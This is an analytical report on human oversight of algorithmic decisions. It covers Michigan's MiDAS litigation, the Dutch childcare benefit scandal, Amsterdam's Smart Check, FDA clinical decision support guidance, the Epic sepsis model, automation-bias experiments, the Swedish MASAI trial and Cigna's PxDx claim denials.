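He and others sued the agency in state court. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people can claim money damages from the state for violations of their right to due process under the Michigan constitution, because no other adequate remedy existed. That right requires fair notice and a chance to be heard before the government takes someone's property. The court held that the plaintiffs could recover damages if they proved their allegations,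 but it did not find that MiDAS had violated their rights.

They never had to, because the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement three months later. Many of the people MiDAS had accused received nothing from the settlement because an earlier ruling on time limits had excluded anyone from whom the agency first collected money before 9 March 2015. By that date, the system had been running for more than 17 months.

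Cahoo's federal lawsuit targeted individual officials and the companies behind MiDAS. In 2020 Judge David Lawson refused to let it proceed as a class action, partly because the amount of human input varied from case to case. He saw strong evidence that the system's procedures fell short of basic due process, but claimants had experienced different failures. The limited staff involvement, which had done little to protect claimants, therefore made it harder for them to sue together.

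In 2023, the appeals court granted two agency supervisors qualified immunity by two votes to one, because no earlier case had clearly established that the questionnaires and notices were unlawful in these circumstances. The four remaining plaintiffs had not lost ongoing benefits, and the agency had taken their money only months or years after sending notices they could have appealed. The majority left open whether the forms violated the Constitution. It also wrote that it would have ruled the same way if employees had carried out every step of the process, although it thought letting a program make findings about intent made no sense.

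FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, and CSG, which advised on the project and managed it, argued that human examiners had decided at least four of the five original plaintiffs' cases, so automation could not have injured them. This defence fits Ben Green's warning that vendors can point to the reviewer when a system causes harm. Lawson rejected the argument because the agency's logic trees had dictated the results whether a person or the computer applied them.

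In 2021 the judge also ruled that a jury could find that both companies had helped cause the violations, even though the agency had the final say. FAST could not defend itself by saying that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. The ruling allowed the claims to go to trial but did not find either company liable. The claims were still pending when the appeals court ruled in June 2023, and it is unclear how they ended.

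## Childcare benefit fraud flags in the Netherlands

The Dutch officials who checked flagged childcare benefit applications did not know why a computer had flagged them. They could clear the applications, and often did, unlike Michigan's examiners, who had to apply the same rules as the software. The Dutch officials worked for the tax authority, which wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters in a scandal that brought down the government in January 2021. The algorithm was only one of several causes of the scandal, and probably not the biggest, though people often blame it.

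### How the model chose files

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, from a third for high earners up to 96% for low earners, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement afterwards, so a parent who misjudged their income or hours can owe a large sum. From April 2013, the tax authority's benefits office used a "risk classification model" to find likely mistakes before paying.

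Each month the model gave new and changed applications a score between 0 and 1. Staff had trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. A high score meant that an application resembled the incorrect ones on several indicators, such as the parent's income, the distance from home to the nursery and the parent's own contribution to the cost. The average score was 0.05, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, and the number depended on how many staff were free.

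One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Not having it raised the score, though never enough by itself to get an application selected. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) in July 2020, found the use of this indicator unlawful and discriminatory. Foreigners qualify for the benefit if they live in the country legally, but the model had no indicator for legal residence. The office had dropped the citizenship indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

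A second letter, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), disclosed that another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was also linked to nationality. Officials checked the childcare or rent benefits of roughly 79,000 people whom the model had selected. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented in this group.

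A check could harm people before the official reached any conclusion. New applicants received nothing until the check ended, which sometimes took months. People already on the benefit kept their old payment but had to wait for any increase they had requested.

### What reviewers were told

The ministry's 2021 letter states that reviewers did not know why the model had selected a file or what the file's score was. They checked the application against the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something seemed wrong. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had already found that reviewers could not see which indicators lay behind a score, and Amnesty International repeated the finding. These accounts are not independent, since Amnesty relied on the regulator and the regulator relied on the tax authority's own statements, but the tax authority had no obvious reason to invent the claim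 that its reviewers lacked this information.

Some officials may have seen a score. The Dutch Ministry of Finance disclosed in 2022 that scores had also gone to a screening team, which could pass them to fraud teams and to staff who assessed files by hand. These officials would not have known from the score alone what was suspicious.

They may also have misunderstood what a flag meant. The benefits office built the model to find applications likely to contain errors, but then confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud, according to the parliamentary inquiry *Blind voor mens en recht*. The office's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), quotes the inquiry on this.

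Parents could not supply the missing reason either. Amnesty, drawing partly on an earlier parliamentary inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht*, reports that the tax authority consistently refused to tell them which information it thought was wrong or which evidence was missing.

### Why an unexplained flag leads to a search for faults

Suppose a single mother gets a high score mainly because her child's nursery is 15 km from her home. A reviewer who knew this could ask her why she chose it, and she could explain that the nursery is next to her office. After confirming the office's address, the reviewer would have no reason left to suspect her.

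A reviewer who knows only that the model picked the file cannot ask that question. The reviewer can only check the application against every legal requirement, which is a much wider search. Suppose an honest parent's file has 20 items that could be incomplete or out of date, each with a 3% chance of a fault. In this invented example, a reviewer who checks everything will find at least one fault in 46% of honest files.

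When a reviewer finds a fault in a flagged file, it may have nothing to do with the distance to the nursery, but the reviewer doesn't know why the file was flagged, so the model appears to have been right. Finding no fault doesn't show that the model was wrong, because the reviewer may have missed something, so reviewers can't learn which flags to distrust. If they had known the reasons for the flags, they might have noticed after fifty files that distant nurseries were usually near a parent's workplace, and told the data specialists. The Ministerie van Financiën accepted in 2021 that this kind of feedback is important.

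The office also used reviewers' findings to retrain the model. This risked creating a feedback loop, because reviewers found faults in the applications the model selected, and those faults became new examples of incorrect applications. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) calls the result a "discriminatory loop". But staff also reviewed some applications chosen at random. According to the ministry, the citizenship indicator lost influence over the years as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality.

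Hiding a system's reasons from a reviewer at first can be good practice, and Stewart and Kukucka recommend something similar for facial recognition scores. But Dutch reviewers presumably knew that these files had been flagged as risky, which could bias them without giving them a specific suspicion to test. The office could have mixed in random files without labelling them, and revealed the model's reasons after the reviewer had formed a first opinion.

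### What the manual checks did

The model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. Reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. They left enough applications unchanged to show that the review was more than a formality, but not that the reductions were correct. The benefits office deliberately left that question out of its study.

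The study recorded how reviewers handled 600 of the childcare files. They wrote to 448 of the applicants for more information and received no full answer from 221. The law required a reminder before the office stopped a payment, but only 71 of the 221 got one. In a sample of 100 parents whose benefit the office had stopped altogether, 88 had not fully answered a letter, and six of those 88 had received a reminder. The Ministerie van Financiën has acknowledged that the office wrongly cut benefits when documents did not arrive or when its own staff failed to record them properly.

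In the childcare sample, 46 of the 67 parents who had objected or asked for a revision succeeded. But the nearly 93,000 selected applications led to only about 3,700 formal objections, or 4%.

The study compared these files with 600 that the office had picked because the benefit was large. It found no sign that reviewers treated the model's selections more harshly. Each group had 500 parents after excluding those sampled because they were already recognised victims. The government later recognised 146 parents in the model's group and 145 in the large-benefit group as victims of the scandal.

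The benefits office's own staff went through the files, though two outside professors checked the design and results. A bigger limitation is that the office considered both groups risky, so it may have mistreated everyone it checked. The comparison also can't show whether giving reasons for the flags would have helped, because a large benefit is no more specific a ground for suspicion than an unexplained score.

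### Harsh law and group investigations

The worst consequences came from how the tax authority treated small faults. On its strict reading of the law, a parent could have to repay the entire benefit because of a small unpaid amount or a missing signature. Suppose a nursery charges €10,000 a year, the state pays €9,000, and the parent pays €900 of the remaining €1,000. The parent could have to repay the full €9,000 because of the missing €100.

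A reviewer who found the missing €100 had the facts right. If flags had come with explanations, fewer reviewers might have looked for it, but even a perfectly accurate reviewer would have produced ruinous debts under the rule requiring full recovery. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for benefit cases, upheld that rule for years, until October 2019.

Comparing childcare benefit with rent benefit gives some idea of how much the outcomes depended on the rules and the sums involved. The office used the same kind of model for both, and reviewers of rent benefit cases had no more information than reviewers of childcare cases. Yet after selection, the office labelled 0.9% of rent benefit cases as involving intent or gross negligence, compared with 11.8% of childcare cases. It could refuse a repayment plan to people who received this label.

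The office sometimes applied this label automatically to debts above a certain amount, which may explain much of the difference. A government letter published by 1848.nl confirms that for twelve days in February 2016 the office labelled every childcare debt above €3,000 a year without further checks, solely to reduce its workload.

Many parents came under suspicion without the model. From 2013 a special team looked for organised fraud, usually by childcare providers. Uitvoering Herstel Toeslagen's *Aanvullende Analyse CAF zaken* (2020) describes how an investigation of a provider or childminding agency led to checks on the parents who used it. Officials also searched by nationality, investigating all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that, in a related case about a fraud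 blacklist, an internal investigation found that tax staff had instructions to use people's nationality and appearance to judge fraud risk.

Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, about 5,500 had been recognised as victims by January 2024. The government had already compensated 19,000 parents by mid-2021, so the model selected fewer than a third of the recognised victims. Its clearest effect was to send poor, single and foreign parents into a harsh process more often than other parents.

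### Victims and compensation in 2026

By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and the government had promised at least €30,000 to everyone it had wrongly accused. The number of families the tax authority wronged is still uncertain. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). NRC based this on accounts from seven people closely involved in the assessments and on internal emails and memos. The ministry will not reclaim the money, which would total at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for other victims.

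By the first half of 2026 the government had finished nearly all its full assessments and was working on claims for additional damages, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). The government wants to make an offer to everyone entitled to them by the end of 2027. But Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling many of these claims completes about 300 a month and needs to complete at least 675. These figures imply a backlog of about 10,000 claims, which would take until mid-2029 to clear at the current pace.

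The cost to the state may grow. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) cited the ruling in their questions to the government, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2021 Amsterdam began a more careful attempt to detect welfare fraud. Its algorithm, Smart Check, picked out applications for social assistance that might need investigation. According to the government's algorithm register on Overheid.nl, it used 15 data points, and an enforcement employee checked its output. The city also tested it for bias based on characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality.

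*Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post by a technology speaker named Mark, describes Smart Check as an "explainable boosting machine". This type of model shows how much each factor adds to a score, so it could have given reviewers the kind of reasons the childcare officials lacked.

MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated what happened next, and the Rainforest Journalism Fund published their account. The first tests revealed bias, so the city revised the algorithm and tried it on real applications. Some bias remained, including against women, and the city scrapped the system after finding that it was still not fair and effective. According to Mark, the early version had unfairly targeted migrants and men, so the revision may have partly moved the bias from one group to another.

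The employee who checked individual applications could hardly have discovered this, because finding out whether an algorithm flags women too often requires comparing many files. Amsterdam made that comparison during a pilot, when it could still abandon the system, much as Ben Green recommends. The benefits office did not properly examine the overall pattern of selections until the end of 2019, when it had used its model for more than six years.

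By December 2024 the benefits office was piloting a new selection model for rent benefit, and planned to complete a human rights assessment before putting it into regular use. According to the office's study, staff must still review every selected application by hand. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advised the government on how EU limits on automated decisions apply to such tools.

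## Clinicians and decision support software

The Dutch officials who checked benefit applications could not see why a model had flagged them. Under US law, software that advises doctors can avoid the rules for medical devices if, among other things, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

### The independent-review criterion

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted decision support software that meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a lab result, and must support a health professional's decision or make recommendations about it. Under the fourth criterion, the maker must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis"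 for each recommendation, and so not rely primarily on it.

This provision is weaker than the other review requirements described so far because it does not require anyone to review anything. The maker only has to intend for the software to let doctors examine the basis for a recommendation, so the software may still qualify if they never do. The exemption also removes the regulator's check on the product, so the clinician partly replaces the kind of institutional oversight that Ben Green recommends.

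In September 2022, the FDA published guidance on how it interprets the criteria (FDA, 2022). It warned that clinicians are more likely to accept software's output uncritically (automation bias) when the software gives a single answer instead of a list, or when they must act too urgently to consider other information. The FDA therefore treated software as a device if it gave a specific directive or supported time-critical decisions.

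FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. The commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

The main relaxation is that FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that makes only one recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic. The National Law Review noted that the 6 January version did not explain how FDA would decide whether only one option was appropriate.

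The treatment of urgent decisions changed less. FDA (2026) moved most of its discussion of time pressure from the third criterion to the fourth, but it still excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendations. The new leniency may apply to a program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, but it does not apply to one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington concludes in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

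FDA dropped its warning that a single answer makes automation bias more likely, but kept its definition of automation bias and its warning about urgency. To satisfy the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and that the software point out missing or unexpected patient data. It adds that some developers may need to test whether users can actually review the recommendations. All of this is advice, because FDA guidance is not binding.

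### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs and needs urgent treatment. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research that associates each hour of delay with a 4% increase in mortality. By FDA's reasoning, software that warns of sepsis seems to fall outside the exemption. But hundreds of hospitals had adopted such a model before FDA issued its 2022 guidance.

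Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital chose.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known test of the first version in 2021. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, they examined 38,455 hospitalisations, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations but identified only 33% of the sepsis cases, missing 1,709.

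In the same data, an alert was only weak evidence of sepsis. About 6,900 hospitalisations triggered one, and 843 of those involved sepsis. An alert therefore raised the probability of sepsis from about 7% to 12%. The absence of an alert lowered it only to about 5%, so doctors would have been wrong to feel reassured when no alert appeared.

Epic had reported better accuracy, partly because it counted sepsis differently. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis, though not wrong, relied on billing codes, which are too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

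The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises because of the order partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion. The score could therefore appear to confirm the judgement that had raised it, much as the lineup in Porcha Woodruff's case appeared to confirm the match that had led to it.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the second version gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 82 to 92% of the time, depending on the health system, compared with 65 to 84% for the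 first. When it caught a case, it typically did so between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, such as ordering antibiotics or a blood culture.

The second version is clearly better, but the researchers did not measure whether it saved lives. Their definition of sepsis also counted only patients whom doctors had tested and treated for infection. If an alert prompted a doctor to order those tests and drugs, the orders could have helped make the alert look correct. The researchers think this effect was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when hospitals switched versions.

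Some patients also develop sepsis too early for the model to help. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded these cases because the model's scores are unreliable that early. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases would catch only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

That 60% threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases, and a nurse responding to individual alerts could not have known. Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, ran the second version on 198,494 visits before deciding whether to show its scores to staff. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, while 95 had moved to the second.

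### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see many false alarms may begin to ignore alarms, including true ones, a problem called alert fatigue. The published results for the sepsis model are enough to calculate how many false alarms staff would face for each true one.

| Version and hospitals | What counts as one alarm | Share of sepsis patients caught | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2021 study | A patient with any alert | 33% | 7 |
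| Version 1, four health systems | A patient with any alert | 60% | 6 to 13 |
| Version 2, four health systems | A patient with any alert | 60% | 3 to 7 |
| Version 2, Mass General Brigham | A patient with any alert | 82% | 8 |
| Version 2, four health systems | Each alert, if sepsis follows within 12 hours | 60% | 20 to 34 |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison between versions because they use the same patients and the same definition of sepsis. The last row describes the same model as the third but counts alerts instead of patients. Because the software recalculates each score every 15 minutes, one patient can set off many alerts. The lower figures are more relevant to a doctor deciding whom to put on a watch list, while the higher ones better reflect the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert.

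If assessing a patient after an alert takes five minutes, staff would spend 1.75 to 3 hours for each true alarm at the rates in the last row. That may be reasonable for catching a deadly condition early, but it leaves staff less time for other patients. If the alerts were independent, there would also be a 61 to 75% chance that the first ten a nurse saw were all false.

A nurse who dismissed every sepsis alert without looking would be right about the next 12 hours 95 to 97% of the time. A careful nurse would dismiss nearly as many, so their override rates would be similar. They would differ on the few true alarms. If the model flags 60% of patients with sepsis and tired staff respond to half of those alerts, the alerts lead to a response for only 30% of patients with sepsis.

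Hospitals can silence repeat alerts after the first. Wong and colleagues found that doing this for eight hours substantially reduced the alert burden, but a low proportion of the remaining alerts were true alarms. They recommend a quick check by a bedside nurse or a team discussion to separate true alarms from false ones, though this adds another reviewer who will face the same false alarms.

### Experiments with wrong advice

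Experiments with planted errors have mostly found that clinicians accept software's advice too readily, although alert fatigue has the opposite effect. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

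| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was, which could lead to unnecessary tests.

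When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists also gave a different rating nearly one time in five. Of the 40 test suggestions, 70% were correct, so a reader who accepted all of them would have scored 70%. If the percentages in the table apply to those 40 images, the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62%, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%, so only the very experienced group did better than the system, and only slightly.

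This calculation is harsh on the radiologists, because two competent readers often choose neighbouring categories on the scale. Every image also came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how well the radiologists would have read the images without one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the figures do not transfer directly to practice because the AI system was simulated.

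Another mammography experiment tracked readers' eye movements. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. They looked at the cancers less often and for less time. In Howard's face-matching experiment, by contrast, volunteers apparently looked just as carefully but accepted a weaker resemblance as a match. If software changes where radiologists look, a radiologist who agrees with a wrong "no cancer" suggestion may never have examined the part of the image that shows the cancer.

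Decision support software can improve clinicians' performance overall even when automation bias causes many of their remaining errors. In a randomised crossover experiment by Wang and colleagues in 2023, 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans of 200 knees, with and without AI assistance. They performed better overall with the AI, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made while using it. As a hypothetical example, suppose clinicians make 20 errors in 100 scans on their own and 11 with AI, five of them because they followed bad advice. The AI would then have reduced their total errors despite causing nearly half of those that remained.

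Wang's team also looked for the kinds of AI output most likely to mislead clinicians and proposed hiding them. They estimated that this would reduce automation bias by about 42%, which is more promising than telling people to be careful. The estimate comes from the same experiment, though, so a hospital would have to check that hiding these outputs worked with new clinicians and scans.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to receive either sound advice from ChatGPT on six cases or advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Doctors who saw the errors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, so training did not fully protect them. Because the trial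 had no untrained group, it cannot show whether training helped.

Chatbots could be harder to review than older software because their writing is fluent and sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Doctors have accepted wrong advice from much plainer systems. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites research in which clinicians accepted wrong computer readings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

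### Explanations and biased models

The FDA's fourth criterion is based on the assumption that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed each nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

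Two of the cases came without AI, to measure how accurate the clinicians were alone. In others, an AI model gave estimates. Sometimes the model was deliberately biased, for example by diagnosing pneumonia too readily in patients over 80. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see explanations, which highlighted the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

With the normal model and explanations, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points. With the biased model, it fell by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations should have revealed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations showed the model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density. Most clinicians either did not notice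 this or did not know what to make of it.

This weakens the argument that Dutch reviewers would have done much better with reasons for the flags, but doesn't refute it. A highlighted patch on an X-ray shows which area influenced the model's output but not why, whereas a person can check a reason such as "the nursery is 15 km from the parent's home". The heat map was also shown alongside a wrong answer, while the Dutch office could have shown its reasons after the reviewer had formed an opinion.

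The result is also only indirect evidence against FDA's criterion, because software that analyses X-rays cannot qualify for the exemption. FDA wants makers to give clinicians information they already understand, such as how a patient's lab results compare with a treatment guideline, and that kind of explanation may work better. But FDA lets makers rely on it without generally requiring them to show that clinicians catch errors, and the experiments are a good reason to require that.

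Explanations may also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It was 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but this further gain was not significant.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who always works with software may gradually become worse at working without it. If so, the second step in the chain of review, noticing an error, would become less likely over time even if the rules and staff stayed the same.

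*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

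All 19 doctors were experienced, so the fall is worrying. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and they had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The patients examined without AI and the doctors' workload may also have differed between the two periods. Three months is a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when no marks appeared on the screen, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

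The study measured performance without AI, so it does not show that the patients examined with AI were worse off. A hospital that always has the software might accept some loss of unaided skill. But the hospital could not then count on the same doctors to catch the software's mistakes, or to manage as well as before when the software fails.

### The Swedish screening trial

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five professional societies, warns of "algorithmic aversion", the opposite of automation bias, in which people reject information because it comes from an algorithm. Both errors occurred in the mammogram experiment. An employer who responded to it only by urging radiologists to be more sceptical might make them reject more correct advice.

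The best evidence that people and AI can work well together in medicine comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of more than 100,000 women attending breast screening, led by Kristina Lång. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of the images and two read those with the highest scores, with the software's marks visible.

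Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, and did 44% fewer readings for the AI group. The rate of false alarms was about the same. Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, since some would never have caused harm. But the researchers also counted interval cancers, which women discover between screenings and which the last screening may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other.

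The interval cancers matter most for judging the review. When the software wrongly gave a cancer a low score, usually only one radiologist read the image, and the eye-tracking experiment suggests that a reassuring prompt makes readers look less carefully. The AI group did not have more interval cancers, as it should have if radiologists had often missed cancers this way.

The software's error rate probably explains much of the contrast with the experiments. Suppose radiologists catch 71% of cancers without AI, 39% of those the AI wrongly clears, and 85% of those it correctly marks. The first two figures come from the eye-tracking experiment, assuming that 71% represents unaided performance, and the third is invented. The radiologists would then catch more cancers with AI than without it as long as the AI missed fewer than about 30% of cancers. Researchers who study automation bias have to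 include errors more often than a good product would make them, because otherwise they would need thousands of images to see any effect.

The reviewers' tasks also differed. A radiologist in the Swedish trial had the whole mammogram, which is evidence independent of the software, and had to examine it whether or not the software had marked anything. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert has to stop other work to look for evidence, and more than nine in ten alerts are not followed by sepsis within 12 hours. An insurer's physician reviewer may have only a file to examine.

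How a hospital combines software with its staff also matters. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes software that replaces one of two readers, software that sorts images by risk, and software that advises a radiologist during the reading. Advice involves the most interaction, so it creates the most opportunity for bias. Sorting could have a subtler effect, because radiologists who know that a batch contains many cancers may change how readily they call an image suspicious. MASAI used both sorting and advice, so its results apply to the two together.

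The Swedish researchers tested the whole process against ordinary screening and followed the women afterwards. Neither the FDA's criterion nor most hospitals buying sepsis software required this. But the trial covered one AI product in one country's screening programme, and its radiologists were mostly experienced. A clinic with junior readers could get worse results from the same software, since inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were right only a fifth of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

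## Insurance physicians who sign algorithmic denials

Former employees of the American health insurer Cigna say that its doctors rejected many claims without opening the patient's file.

### What the rules require

An American insurer can refuse to pay for administrative reasons, such as a lapsed policy, which a computer can check. It can also refuse because it considers a treatment medically unnecessary, which means disagreeing with the patient's own doctor. Many states therefore require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. According to Rucker, Miller and Armstrong's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), regulators expect these doctors, known as medical directors, to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and apply their own expertise.

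Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has a similar rule for Medicare Advantage, its privately run version. Before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another suitable professional must review the denial. The decision must be based on the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, told insurers that they could use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient would need care, but could not end coverage based on the prediction alone.

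California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent professional may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own circumstances. A law Arizona passed in 2025 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgement. Neither law sets a minimum review time, and such state laws mostly don't apply to Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides them.

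CMS has also promised clinician review in WISeR, a pilot it scheduled for six states from January 2026 to the end of 2031. It brings advance approval of certain treatments to traditional Medicare, which has rarely required it. Under the plan, private companies screen requests with AI and other software, and a licensed clinician makes any final decision to refuse one. CMS also planned to pay the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. This would give the companies a reason to want their clinicians to refuse requests.

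### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna's rules do not accept. A medical director then signs the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told Rucker and colleagues, whose article for the news organisation ProPublica drew on internal company records.

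Those records show that Cigna doctors used this method to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The total was about 100 hours of doctors' time. Someone reading four words a second gets through about five words in 1.2 seconds, which might cover the patient's name and the name of the test.

Some files may have received proper attention, but there cannot have been many. Two minutes on each of just 1% of the cases would have used up all 100 hours the doctors spent. Giving every case five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months, instead of less than a third of one doctor's time.

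One of the denials concerned Nick van Terheyden, a physician with persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a blood test in 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The medical director who signed the letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month of 2022, according to Rucker and colleagues. A reviewer who opened van Terheyden's file would presumably have seen why his doctor ordered the test, but former employees say that medical directors using PxDx saw no patient records, so their signatures met the review requirement only on paper.

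According to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, Cigna called a lawsuit over PxDx "baseless" and said that the system handles only a small subset of services. Even if that is true, the system can still affect many people. At the pace in the records, Cigna would issue 1.8 million PxDx denials a year, about one for every ten of the 18 million people whose plans it covers or administers.

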